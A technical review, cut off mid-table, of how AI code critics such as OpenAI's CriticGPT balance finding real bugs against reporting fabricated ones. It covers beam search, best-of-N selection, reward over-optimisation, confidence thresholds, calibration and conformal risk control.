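Most of the paper's results for "CriticGPT" are for the trained critic with FSBS at the 50th percentile. The percentiles are relative to each model's own critiques, so the same setting gives ChatGPT two more highlights than CriticGPT. The median candidate would have had three highlights if both models had written exactly one new highlight per round. The averages suggest that CriticGPT usually wrote about one more highlight than the search required, and ChatGPT about three more.

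These are averages, so individual critiques can be longer or shorter at the same setting. The rule selects longer critiques when extra comments lower the reward score less. A fixed limit on the number of comments could not adapt in this way.

### Results on bugs that people had found

McAleese and colleagues plotted the trade-off curve on Human Detected Bugs, a set of ChatGPT programming answers for which a rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem. CriticGPT's training data, by contrast, consisted mostly of programs with inserted bugs.

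From the contractors' side-by-side ratings, the team worked out how often one system's critiques beat another's on comprehensiveness, and how often they did so on avoiding hallucinated problems and nitpicks. It then converted the results to Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players, in which

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two systems' scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

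Without the search, CriticGPT's critiques had much higher precision than those of the production version of ChatGPT, but they could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to the critic's caution and partly to its smaller amount of training compute. FSBS made the critiques more comprehensive, but across the four length settings, spurious claims became more common as comprehensiveness rose. The team doesn't know which balance between the two would help raters most.

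At the 50th-percentile setting, CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than prompted ChatGPT, with a substantially lower rate of hallucinated problems and nitpicks. Contractors preferred its critiques in 62.7% of comparisons (69% confidence interval 59.6% to 65.8%), a lead of about 90 Elo points. A 95% interval would run from roughly 57% to 69%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it reflects style and general usefulness as well as accuracy, and McAleese and colleagues still describe the absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as "quite high".

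The team also ran FSBS on ChatGPT's critiques, using the reward model trained for CriticGPT. The critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision, and ChatGPT's settings covered less of the frontier than CriticGPT's did.

Some of that difference may come from the raters' form, whose questions about fake problems and nitpicks penalize long critiques. If every highlight in both models' critiques had the same 10% chance of being spurious, CriticGPT's critiques would contain at least one spurious claim 19% to 41% of the time across the four settings, and ChatGPT's 34% to 52%. ChatGPT would then fail to match CriticGPT's lowest rates only because its shortest setting was as long as CriticGPT's middle one.

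Comparing the settings at equal length would remove this effect, and they do overlap at four and five highlights. McAleese and colleagues plot these points but don't report their numerical values, and they describe the ChatGPT combination only as "less effective".

The same arithmetic affects the curve for CriticGPT alone. It would slope downward on these axes even if the fifth comment were as reliable as the second. The curve therefore shows the tradeoff a reader faces when asking for longer critiques, but not how quickly precision per claim declines.

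### What moved the curve

The complete system beat prompted ChatGPT on both comprehensiveness and spurious claims, so it did more than trade one error for the other. It differed from the baseline in its trained critic, the reward model's selection among candidates, and the length modifier.

The length modifier can't explain the improvement, because it changes neither the candidates nor their reward scores.

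The evidence that training helped is stronger. Production ChatGPT was trained with far more data and compute than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues also trained a smaller ChatGPT baseline with a setup closer to CriticGPT's, choosing the version that caught the most inserted bugs on validation data. CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall than this baseline on Human Detected Bugs, and neither model used FSBS, so search does not explain the difference. The comparison with production ChatGPT is harder to interpret because CriticGPT without search had higher precision but lower recall, which could happen if both models were on the same precision-recall curve.

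Running FSBS on ChatGPT also suggests that the critic matters. The search and reward model were the same in both cases, but ChatGPT's candidates gave a less useful range of operating points. The difference in length makes it hard to say how large this effect was.

Most of the evidence is ambiguous about whether the reward model's ranking helps. Models with FSBS generally caught more inserted bugs and wrote more comprehensive critiques of human-detected bugs than the same models without it. But both measures depend on finding flaws, and neither counts false claims. Longer critiques would probably improve both even if the search chose among its candidates at random.

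More direct evidence about the ranking comes from McAleese and colleagues' use of reward scores to decide which ChatGPT answers people should review. They prioritized answers whose sampled critique scored high, which increased the chance of catching a problem and reduced the rate of hallucinations. Because both improved, the score must carry some information about whether a critique is right. However, they were choosing among different answers, while FSBS has to choose among critiques of the same answer. Part of the effect could come from answers with obvious bugs, which any critic would describe correctly.

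The paper doesn't report the comparison needed to isolate the search's contribution, which is a plain best-of-28 test that samples 28 ordinary critiques, scores them with the same reward model, and applies the same length modifier. If best-of-28 matched FSBS at equal length, the forced highlights and successive rounds would add nothing beyond ordinary selection. A second useful control would force the same number of highlights but pick among the continuations at random. The gap between that control and FSBS would measure how much the reward model's choices contribute.

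Forcing would plausibly still matter. CriticGPT without search writes concise critiques, so 28 ordinary samples might include few with five highlights, leaving the reward model little to choose from at that length. Forcing adds longer critiques to the pool, which could extend the curve to higher recall. The published comparisons don't settle whether it also improves precision at the recall CriticGPT already reached.

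Differences in compute also complicate the comparison. FSBS samples 28 continuations and scores each one, whereas the critics without search write a single critique. Later rounds reuse the text of the critiques they extend, so the search should generate less text than 28 separate critiques of the same final length. But it has to finish each round before starting the next, while a best-of-28 procedure could generate all its samples at once.

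### Beam search with other scorers

Some of the missing comparisons appear in experiments where models answer questions or write programs instead of critiques. Because the tasks differ, the results show what can happen in this kind of search but can't be used as figures for CriticGPT.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared two scorers while keeping the model and search the same. One was perplexity, which measures the model's confidence in its own text, and the other was a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. They tested three models of seven to eight billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions in ten subjects. At its widest setting, the search kept four partial solutions and sampled four continuations of each, twice as many as a later round of FSBS.

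| Model | Change in accuracy with perplexity | Change in accuracy with the process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The changes compare the widest search with single-sample decoding, which involves no selection. Searching more widely helped only when the scores tracked correctness well enough. If the same is true of critiques, any outward shift from FSBS is due mainly to its reward model, and the same search with a poor reward model could make critiques worse.

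Best-of-N selection can be more dependable than beam search. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both on open-ended medical and scientific questions, with a language model as judge and a checklist of criteria for each question. When the judge chose among complete answers, the chosen answer beat a single direct answer in all 32 settings. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 samples to 17.2 points with 40.

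Their beam search was less consistent. One configuration sampled eight continuations at each step and kept two, as FSBS does after its opening round. It beat a direct answer in six of eight comparisons. The two exceptions were both Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, where it scored 45.4 or 49.1, depending on the judge, against 55.1 for a direct answer. Sampling 20 continuations and keeping five still left it slightly below the direct answer. The two methods weren't matched for compute, so the results don't show which would be better if they were, but they do show that the untested best-of-28 baseline could have been strong.

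The judge's size can also matter. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark of language models as judges, the judge ranked ten candidates at each step of a solution and kept five. In mathematics, this search helped more when the judge was large relative to the model writing the solutions, and smaller judges generally made the results worse. In programming, it made the results worse at every size ratio. OpenAI's reward model and critic started from the same checkpoint, so FSBS didn't have a much larger judge.

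The scorers in these searches have to judge unfinished work, and the first half of a program may give little sign of whether the whole will run. In FSBS, each continuation is a finished critique, and a comment on a quoted passage can mostly be judged on its own. OpenAI had also trained its reward model specifically on critiques. For both reasons, FSBS could plausibly do better than general-purpose judges do in step-by-step search.

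Discarding candidates early remains a risk. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, unless the best solution's early steps are competitive enough to survive selection, there are cases in which a search that keeps one candidate discards that solution with probability at least 3/4, no matter how many samples it takes. The proof concerns selection by likelihood, whereas FSBS selects by reward score and keeps two critiques. But a critique could still open with an unimpressive comment and be discarded before the critic reached a serious bug. Returning discarded critiques to the final pool doesn't solve this, because the comment about the bug was never written.

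### Later use

No published study appears to have replicated FSBS, and no later critic appears to use it. Anyone replicating it would have to collect new human comparisons, since OpenAI did not release its dataset.

In later work at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because its designers had built it for simpler tasks. They use written guidelines to adjust their code reviewer's balance between recall and false alarms, whereas FSBS used a numerical modifier. With a small inference budget, the reviewer recovered a large share of the serious issues that people had already confirmed, and a larger budget mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. FSBS used its extra compute for longer critiques and more candidates, so it relied on the reward model to limit false alarms.

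## Best-of-N selection and rejection of whole critiques

Best-of-N selection samples N complete critiques of an answer, scores each one and outputs the highest scorer. It is simpler than FSBS, which extends a critique comment by comment. Rejection sampling adds a bar: it outputs the best critique only if its score clears the bar, and otherwise outputs nothing. (Some papers use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-N. Here the term always implies a bar.)

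### Abstaining on sound answers

Like FSBS, best-of-N always outputs a critique, so on a flawless answer even a perfect reward model can usually only pick the least bad of several false or petty ones. This matters more when more of the answers are sound. If 900 of 1,000 answers are sound, best-of-N still attaches a critique to every answer, and about 900 of those critiques describe no real flaw, whatever N is.

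Now suppose a developer adds a bar. A critique of a sound answer clears it 1% of the time, and a critique of a flawed answer identifies the flaw and clears the bar 20% of the time. Leaving aside false critiques of the flawed answers, the results are:

| Method | Sound answers that get a critique | Flawed answers whose flaw is reported | Share of critiques that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, no bar | 900 | at most 100 | at most 10% |
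| 1 sample with the bar | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 8 samples with the bar | 70 | 83 | 54% |
| 28 samples with the bar | 221 | 100 | 31% |

Requiring a minimum score removes most of the false critiques, but many of them return as N grows, because each extra sample is another chance for a fabricated flaw to score well. To keep false alarms at 1% of sound answers with eight samples, the developer would have to raise the minimum until only 0.13% of individual critiques of sound answers passed, which would also exclude some correct critiques.

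Unlike best-of-N, a fixed score threshold also needs scores that are comparable across answers. CriticGPT's reward model learned from contractors' rankings of critiques of the same program. If it added two points to every critique of one program, their order would not change, so the rankings alone don't prevent such shifts. With such shifts, a single threshold would be lenient on some programs and strict on others.

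### Selection by a model's own helpfulness score

OpenAI researchers had worked with both ideas two years before CriticGPT. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to summarize some aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. The same model learned to predict whether a summary had any flaw (its *critiqueability*) and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. For the second prediction, the team collected about 42,000 human judgments of critiques. The helpfulness score is

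P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

where the probabilities are the model's own for the two possible verdicts on the critique.

The critic's input always included a "Yes" to the question of whether the summary deserved criticism, so it wrote a critique even if the summary was perfect. The team noted that a developer could use the critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score to decide whether to keep it.

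The printed samples suggest that selecting critiques by score could favor minor flaws and discard useful critiques. For one summary, all five distinct critiques concerned the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", so best-of-N would have output a spelling correction. Two of these critiques differed only by a full stop but scored 0.730 and 0.704. For a summary of an article about the coronavirus, the highest-scoring critique (0.892) was that the last sentence was irrelevant, while a critique that pointed out a false statement about a Navy hospital ship scored 0.779. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their helpfulness model favored nitpicks over severe problems. A third summary had a critiqueability score of only 0.364, so a threshold of 0.5 would have suppressed all critiques of it, including two that a labeler marked as helpful.

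To test selection, the team sampled N critiques, kept the one with the highest helpfulness score and had the model use it to revise its summary. Revisions tended to improve as N grew, though the results were noisy, and they beat revisions written without a critique only when the critique came from best-of-N. However, sampling eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best appeared to be a better use of compute. The team measured the quality of the revised summaries, not the number of fabricated flaws, so the experiment shows that the helpfulness score was informative but not how selection changed precision.

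### Critique selection since 2025

Later work mostly trains a separate model to score critiques, or checks what happens when another model follows them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) samples several critiques that each rate a set of responses from 1 to 10. A "meta reward model" scores the critiques, and only the higher-scoring half contribute to the final rating. The meta reward model learns to predict whether a critique's ratings agree with the known ranking of the responses, so a critique can count as correct even if some of its complaints are false.

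*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the same weakness in training a proof checker, which could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The developers therefore trained a second model to assess whether the reported issues exist and justify the score, and used its feedback to train the checker.

*MMC* (2025) trains critics for models that reason about images. It has a model revise its answer ten times using each critique, and keeps the critique if at least three revisions are correct. A useless critique can pass this test, because a model that would be right 30% of the time regardless has a 62% chance of at least three correct answers in ten. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore requires the critique to be relevant and useful as guidance, in addition to requiring a correct revised answer. Both methods require the correct answer in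 advance, so they can filter training data but can't screen critiques of a new program whose flaws are unknown.

### Why the highest score overstates quality

A reward score is quality plus error, so choosing the highest score favors critiques with large positive errors as well as those with high quality. Dalal and colleagues analyse this *overestimation bias* for beam search, and the same argument applies to best-of-N. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If all N critiques are equally good, the winner's score overstates its quality by 1.03σ on average when N is 4, and by more as N grows.

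The bias can also change which critique wins. Suppose one critique identifies a real flaw and the other N − 1 report fabricated ones, and the real critique's quality is 2σ higher than the others':

| N | Average error of the winner if all critiques are equally good | Chance that the real critique beats N − 1 fabricated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 82% |
| 28 | 2.01σ | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 32% |

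With 28 candidates, the luckiest fabricated critique gains about 2σ from its error, which cancels the real critique's advantage. Dalal and colleagues estimate the largest useful pool as

1 + exp(Δ² ÷ 2σ²)

where Δ is the gap in quality. For Δ = 2σ, the formula gives about 8 candidates. But selection still helps beyond that point in this example: with 28 candidates, a random choice would pick the real critique only 4% of the time. The analysis also assumes that there is just one good candidate, however large the pool. If extra samples bring real and fabricated critiques in constant proportion, and both have normal errors of the same size, a larger N makes the winner more likely to be real.

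*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if quality and error are independent and normal, higher scores still mean higher quality on average, and the error only reduces the gain. If the two have equal variance, for instance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. A larger N therefore makes best-of-N output worse only if there is some other kind of error.

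Persuasive fabricated flaws could supply it. McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims, so a reward model trained on their ratings could overrate a confident falsehood about a little-known library. Suppose that 30% of sampled critiques identify a real flaw, 68% make ordinary false claims that score lower, and 2% contain a fabricated flaw so persuasive that it outscores everything else. Best-of-N then outputs a real flaw only if the pool contains at least one real critique and no persuasive fabrication, which has probability 0.98^N − 0.68^N:

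| N | Chance that the pool has a persuasive fabrication | Chance that the output identifies a real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 4 | 8% | 71% |
| 8 | 15% | 81% |
| 28 | 43% | 57% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% |

The reward score of the output keeps rising throughout. This pattern, in which true quality falls while the score improves, is called *reward over-optimisation*.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of it, on answers to ordinary instructions and not on critiques. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. Its preferences trained smaller reward models, which then chose among N sampled answers. As N grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell. The curve followed

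gold score = d(α − βd), with d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The peak is at d = α/2β. Since d is 0.80 for 4 samples, 1.54 for 28, 1.90 for 100 and 3.16 for 60,000, the pressure on the reward model grows slowly with N. Larger reward models trained on more comparisons generally reached higher gold scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the training data more systematically, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and tried values of N up to 8,192. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40%. For their smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact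 formula. Their theory also implies that the useful N increases with the amount of relevant data.

By these standards, the 28 candidates in FSBS are a small pool for a reward model trained on tens of thousands of critiques. But CriticGPT had already learned to maximise the same model's scores, so N understates the total optimisation pressure. No published experiment appears to trace the rise and fall for critiques. The closest is a noisy result from Saunders and colleagues, who chose among N summaries by the severity of a critique of each. Choosing from four summaries worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than from four.

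Developers can look for signs of an unreliable scorer without labels by checking the margin between the top two candidates. When Dalal and colleagues used a model's confidence in its own text as the score, the top two were within 0.1 of each other in 44% of 2,770 selections. In one case, a wrong solution beat a correct one by 0.009. Narrow margins suggest that the scorer is choosing almost at random, though they can also mean that the leading candidates are equally good. This check would miss a persuasive fabrication that wins by a wide margin.

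### Three real flaws and one invented one

Suppose a program has four real flaws. Critique A reports three of them and one fabricated flaw, while critique B reports two real flaws and nothing false. Best-of-N returns one whole critique, so it can output A with its fabricated flaw or B with one fewer real flaw. Rejecting every critique that contains a false claim would also discard the three real flaws in A.

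In a similar case, McAleese and colleagues compare a critique that describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that contains only two minor quibbles. They consider the partly false critique arguably more useful. A reward model that learned this preference would be right to choose it, but the reader would still get the false claim.

Longer critiques are less likely to be free of false claims. If each claim independently has a 75% chance of being real, 32% of four-claim critiques contain no false claims, compared with only 6% of ten-claim critiques. Even with a perfect scorer, finding a clean critique would take about 3 samples on average for four claims and about 18 for ten. A perfect filter on individual claims could remove the false ones from a single sample, though it could not add real flaws that the critique had missed.

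The problem was smaller for Saunders and colleagues, who asked labelers to limit each critique to one issue. Selecting a critique was therefore close to selecting a claim, but it meant discarding all the other critiques. People were better at comparing two summaries when they had eight critiques of each than when they had only the highest-scoring critique of each.

Editing a critique can remove its bad claims and keep the good ones. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a CriticGPT critique as a starting point, and the contractors often kept some comments and deleted others. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems. They were beyond the trade-off curve that the model reached alone, but producing them required human reviewers.

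### Choosing which answers people review

Critique scores can also help decide which answers people should review first. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers with high-scoring critiques, reviews caught more problems and included fewer hallucinated ones, though they give no figures for either effect. In the example of 1,000 answers, sampling one critique per answer and keeping only those that meet a minimum score selects 29 answers, 20 of them with a correctly reported flaw. A random selection of 29 answers would contain only about 3 flawed ones on average.

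This ordering can therefore reduce both errors for a fixed number of reviews. But it doesn't improve any critique, and people still miss flaws in the answers they never reach. The result also suggests that the reward scores were at least roughly comparable across answers, even though the rankings behind them did not guarantee it.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use scores for the opposite purpose, to decide which AI-written solutions experts can skip. A model looks for errors in the whole solution and in successively smaller parts of it, and further model calls estimate how likely each proposed error is to be real and serious. The solution's score is the highest score among its proposed errors, or zero if there are none. The system rejects solutions above a threshold and sends the rest to experts. A fabricated flaw that scores too high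 does more harm here than in OpenAI's review queue, where it wastes a reviewer's time, because it can get a valid solution rejected before anyone reads it.

Nie and colleagues fixed the share of valid solutions that the system could wrongly reject and compared how many invalid ones it caught. On a set of competition problems, with a 5% limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the checker, scoring individual errors caught 70.4% of invalid solutions, while voting on whole solutions caught 38.4%. If 5% of solutions were valid, experts would read about 7 solutions for each valid one they found with error scoring, compared with about 13 with voting. Averaged over three benchmarks with the same checker, error scoring cut reviews of invalid solutions by 46% compared with voting. Both methods had the same limit on wrong rejections, so the gain came from better scores. The team chose thresholds using solutions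 whose validity they already knew, whereas a real deployment would have to estimate the thresholds.

In the same experiment, one overrated error in a valid solution could keep the system from rejecting any invalid ones. This happened on the competition problems when the team allowed no wrong rejections, because no invalid solution scored higher than the highest-scoring valid one. After further training of the model that judged the proposed errors, the system caught 85.8% of invalid solutions under the same limit.

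## Confidence thresholds and instructions about strictness

If every claim in a critique has its own score, a developer can set a threshold and show readers only the claims that score above it. This can remove a fabricated flaw while keeping the real ones in the same critique. How much it helps depends mostly on where the score comes from.

### Token probabilities

The score that takes the least computation uses the probability the critic model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. A developer with access to these probabilities can score a claim without further model calls. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole claim, but this penalizes long claims, so researchers usually take the average or the lowest token probability instead.

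*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores for 14 models that repaired bugs, patched vulnerabilities and revised code in response to review comments. The lowest token probability generally worked best. Most tokens in a code revision are routine, so averaging hides the few that determine whether the revision is right.

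The same could hold for critiques, where one wrong function name can make a claim false. But no published study appears to have tested token probabilities on a critic's claims, and there is reason to expect them to work less well for this purpose. A true claim can get a low probability because its wording is unusual, and a common complaint, such as that an input check is missing, can get a high probability even when the program has the check.

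A better confidence score can keep more correct edits at the same precision. In *Fix Bugs with Transformer through a Neural-Symbolic Edit Grammar*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2022) had a model propose five edits for each buggy program. They scored the edits both by the model's own probability and by the sum of that probability and the scores of two trained rerankers. When the system always gave its top edit, 24% of its edits were correct. Raising the threshold until half were correct kept 38.4% of the correct edits with the reranking score, but only 22.4% with the raw probability. For 1,000 programs, that is about 92 correct edits against a little over 50, each with an equal number of wrong ones. The reranking score had higher recall at every level of precision.

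Training a scorer did not always improve accuracy. One reranker, used on its own, initially lowered the accuracy of the top edit from 22.4% to 18.5% because it had overfitted its training data.

### Confidence stated by the critic

A developer can also add one line to the prompt asking the critic how sure it is. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this on Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Twelve models reviewed 114 correct modules and 114 buggy ones, and gave each a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short reason. The confidence applies to the verdict on the whole module, so the results are only a rough guide to how well critics would rate their confidence in single claims.

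The models that reasoned at length were fairly well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 3 percentage points above its accuracy, and Claude Haiku 5.5's was about 7 points below. Models that answered briefly were much too confident. GPT-4.1 was right on 70% of modules, but its average confidence was about 95%.

A confidence threshold would have been nearly useless for Gemma 4, which reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules. It was wrong on 48 modules, so it was fully confident in at least 44 of its errors. No threshold could have removed more than four errors without discarding almost all of its answers.

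### Trained scorers

A trained scorer needs thousands of labeled past claims. Atlassian fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on more than 53,000 comments from its code reviewer, each labeled by whether the programmer later changed the line in question. The company chose the threshold by A/B testing. With the filter, programmers changed the code after 40% to 45% of comments, close to the 45% for human reviewers, while the share of code changes that received comments stayed about the same.

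This scorer reads only the text of the comment, not the program. It can learn which kinds of comment programmers act on, but it gives the same comment the same score whether it is true or false of the program under review. The filter is therefore probably better at removing nitpicks than at removing well-worded fabrications.

*BitsAI-CR* (2025), which describes another code-review system, reports that a filter raised precision from 54.5% to 67.1%. If both figures come from the same pool of comments, the odds that a comment is correct rose by a factor of 1.7, so the filter kept correct comments at 1.7 times the rate of incorrect ones. For example, if it kept 80% of the correct comments, it also kept 47% of the incorrect ones. This is modestly better than deleting comments at random.

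### A second model as grader

Several code review systems use a second model to grade each comment, which needs no training data but requires an extra call. Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that reach 80. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) uses separate scores for whether a comment is a nitpick, whether it describes a fake problem and how serious the issue is. The system discards comments that score 4 or below on either of the first two, ranks the rest by severity and keeps the top few.

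Uber's reviewer sets a different threshold for each programming language, type of comment and specialised prompt used to generate comments. Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025), in *uReview*, report that engineers who rate its comments mark 75% as useful. The company also tested several pairs of models on code with known issues. With Claude 4 Sonnet writing the comments, F1 was 4.5 points higher with o4-mini-high as the grader than with GPT-4.1. The difference could reflect better grading or a better-placed threshold, and the comparison doesn't show which. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 talk, Uber still uses several generators and rates and filters their comments before engineers see them.

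In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, scoring individual errors caught far more invalid solutions than voting on whole solutions did. This is still the best evidence that grading single claims can improve the trade-off between recall and fabricated flaws.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, for every value s,

P(claim is real | score = s) = s

Researchers usually measure miscalibration by grouping claims with similar scores and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its share of real claims. This average is called the *expected calibration error*.

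Suppose a critic states confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for three groups of claims, of which 60%, 40% and 20% turn out to be real. A developer who wants to report only claims that are more likely real than not might set the threshold at 0.5, which would let all three groups through. Calibration replaces the scores with 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the same threshold keeps only the first group. Because calibration leaves the groups in the same order, the developer could have reached the same operating point by setting the original threshold at 0.8. Calibration therefore helps the developer choose a threshold but doesn't improve the tradeoff curve between recall and fabricated flaws.

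The most common method for code models is *Platt scaling*, which fits

calibrated score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ws + b)))

to labelled examples. If w is positive, the function always increases and cannot reorder the claims. If w is close to zero, every claim gets almost the same score. When 40% of all claims are real, a scorer that gives each one 0.4 is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell any of them apart.

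In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Platt scaling reduced the average token probabilities to a single value for five of the 14 models on one bug-repair task. Averages over the whole output still had the lowest calibration error for several models, although their scores fell in only two or three of the available bins. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found more generally that expected calibration error does not distinguish between a model that is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones and a model whose threshold is merely in a different place.

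Calibrating groups separately can change how outputs rank by confidence. Lin and colleagues also sorted similar inputs into clusters and fitted a separate curve for each. For the largest CodeLlama model on revisions after code review, this cut the calibration error of the lowest-token score from 0.21 to 0.10. The Brier score improved less, from 0.25 to 0.22. It is the mean squared gap between score and outcome, and it also reflects how well the scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Uber's separate thresholds work similarly because a security comment may be kept at a score that would eliminate a style comment.

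### Cuts with a guaranteed error rate

A calibrated score is still an estimate, but *conformal risk control* chooses a threshold that keeps an average error below a stated limit even if the scores are poor. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes it as calibrating a parameter to bound a monotone expected loss, meaning one that never increases when the threshold is raised.

The method needs n answers whose critiques someone has already checked. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on answer i at threshold λ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer picks the lowest λ for which

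(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next answer. The expected loss on that answer is then at most α. For example, the loss could be 1 if a critique keeps any fabricated flaw and 0 otherwise. With 199 checked answers and an α of 10%, the developer picks the lowest threshold at which at most 19 critiques keep a fabricated flaw.

This recipe doesn't apply directly to precision, because raising the threshold may delete a real claim and leave a false one, so the share of false claims can rise. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters statements by models that describe images, instead tests a series of thresholds and adds a safety margin to the error rate observed at each. It guarantees that, in expectation, at least 83% of the statements it keeps are factual. For a single threshold and 90% confidence, the usual margin is √(ln 10 ÷ 2n), where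 n is the number of checked answers. With 200 answers the margin is 7.6 percentage points, so certifying an error limit of 10% would require an observed rate of 2.4% or less. With 100 answers it is 10.7 points, so no threshold could meet that limit, even with no observed errors.

A developer can guarantee recall instead. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) does this for a detector of hallucinated answers by calibrating only on hallucinated answers. For a critic, the developer would calibrate on a set of known real flaws. Flaws that the critic never mentioned would have to count as misses, and if they made up more than 20% of the set, no threshold could guarantee 80% recall.

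The method picks a point on the scorer's existing tradeoff between missed and fabricated flaws, and each guarantee limits only one of these errors. With a poor scorer, the developer can meet a recall target only by reporting nearly everything, and a limit on fabricated flaws only by reporting very little.

The conformal guarantee also assumes that the checked answers and the new ones are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they could have come in any order from the same source. A new repository or an updated critic can break this assumption. Atlassian, which did not use conformal methods, had a similar problem when it extended its filter from a few repositories to all of them. The share of comments that led to code changes fell from about 40% to 33%, and recovered only after retraining on the new data. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. *Capability Self-Assessment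 in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each kind of input are generally impossible with finite samples, so a 10% overall error rate could hide a much higher rate in one programming language.

No published study appears to have applied conformal risk control to a critic's claims. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) comes closest. It uses scores for the risk of an error at each step of a solution to decide how many opening steps to keep, while limiting the probability that those steps contain an annotated error. This certifies the steps before any reported flaw, but not the report itself.

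The method might suit critiques better than ordinary prose, because a list of separate comments needs no repair after some are deleted. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that deleting claims often leaves an answer incomplete or unhelpful, and that having a model repair the gaps can introduce new fabrications.

### Thresholds set in words

Developers can also skip the score and tell the critic how strict to be, as OpenAI does with its code reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues varied the instructions from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to "share as many findings ...". With looser instructions, the reviewers found more real bugs but also made more spurious comments. Changing the wording therefore had the same effect as moving a numerical threshold. By contrast, the newer GPT-5.1-Codex improved on GPT-5 in both precision and recall.

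Unlike a numerical threshold, a strictness instruction acts while the critic is working, so a developer who wants a longer list has to run the critic again. Strict wording also combines certainty with severity, and might suppress a minor bug that the critic is sure about. Nobody can tell from the wording alone which operating point it will produce. Models reliably follow instructions about strictness, but the size of the effect varies widely between them. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict rubric with a lenient one, between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes were in the expected direction.

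Prompts can change how strict a model is without mentioning strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a longer and more detailed prompt cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed comparable. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether programs met their specifications. On one set of programming problems, also asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to 0 but raised the share of correct programs it rejected from 36% to 74%. Asking for a fix as well raised that share to 88%. On another set, however, Mistral Small accepted more buggy programs when asked for an explanation.

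*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's accuracy can change because it distinguishes good work from bad more clearly or because it has become more suspicious. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. If H is the share of flawed programs that the critic rejects and A the share of correct programs that it rejects, then

d′ = z(H) − z(A)

c = −½[z(H) + z(A)]

where z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the critic separates flawed programs from correct ones, and c measures its reluctance to reject. A pure change of strictness moves c and leaves d′ alone. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses these formulas to study when models refuse unsafe requests, and its title gives the result.

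The formulas also apply to the published results of Jin and Chen and of Mahmud. In their longer prompt, Jin and Chen asked the model for an explanation and a fix after its verdict. In the revised prompt, Mahmud asked the model to trace the program's behaviour before giving a verdict.

| Model and change of prompt | Flawed programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, explanation and fix added | 91.5% → 94.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 2.03 → 2.01 |
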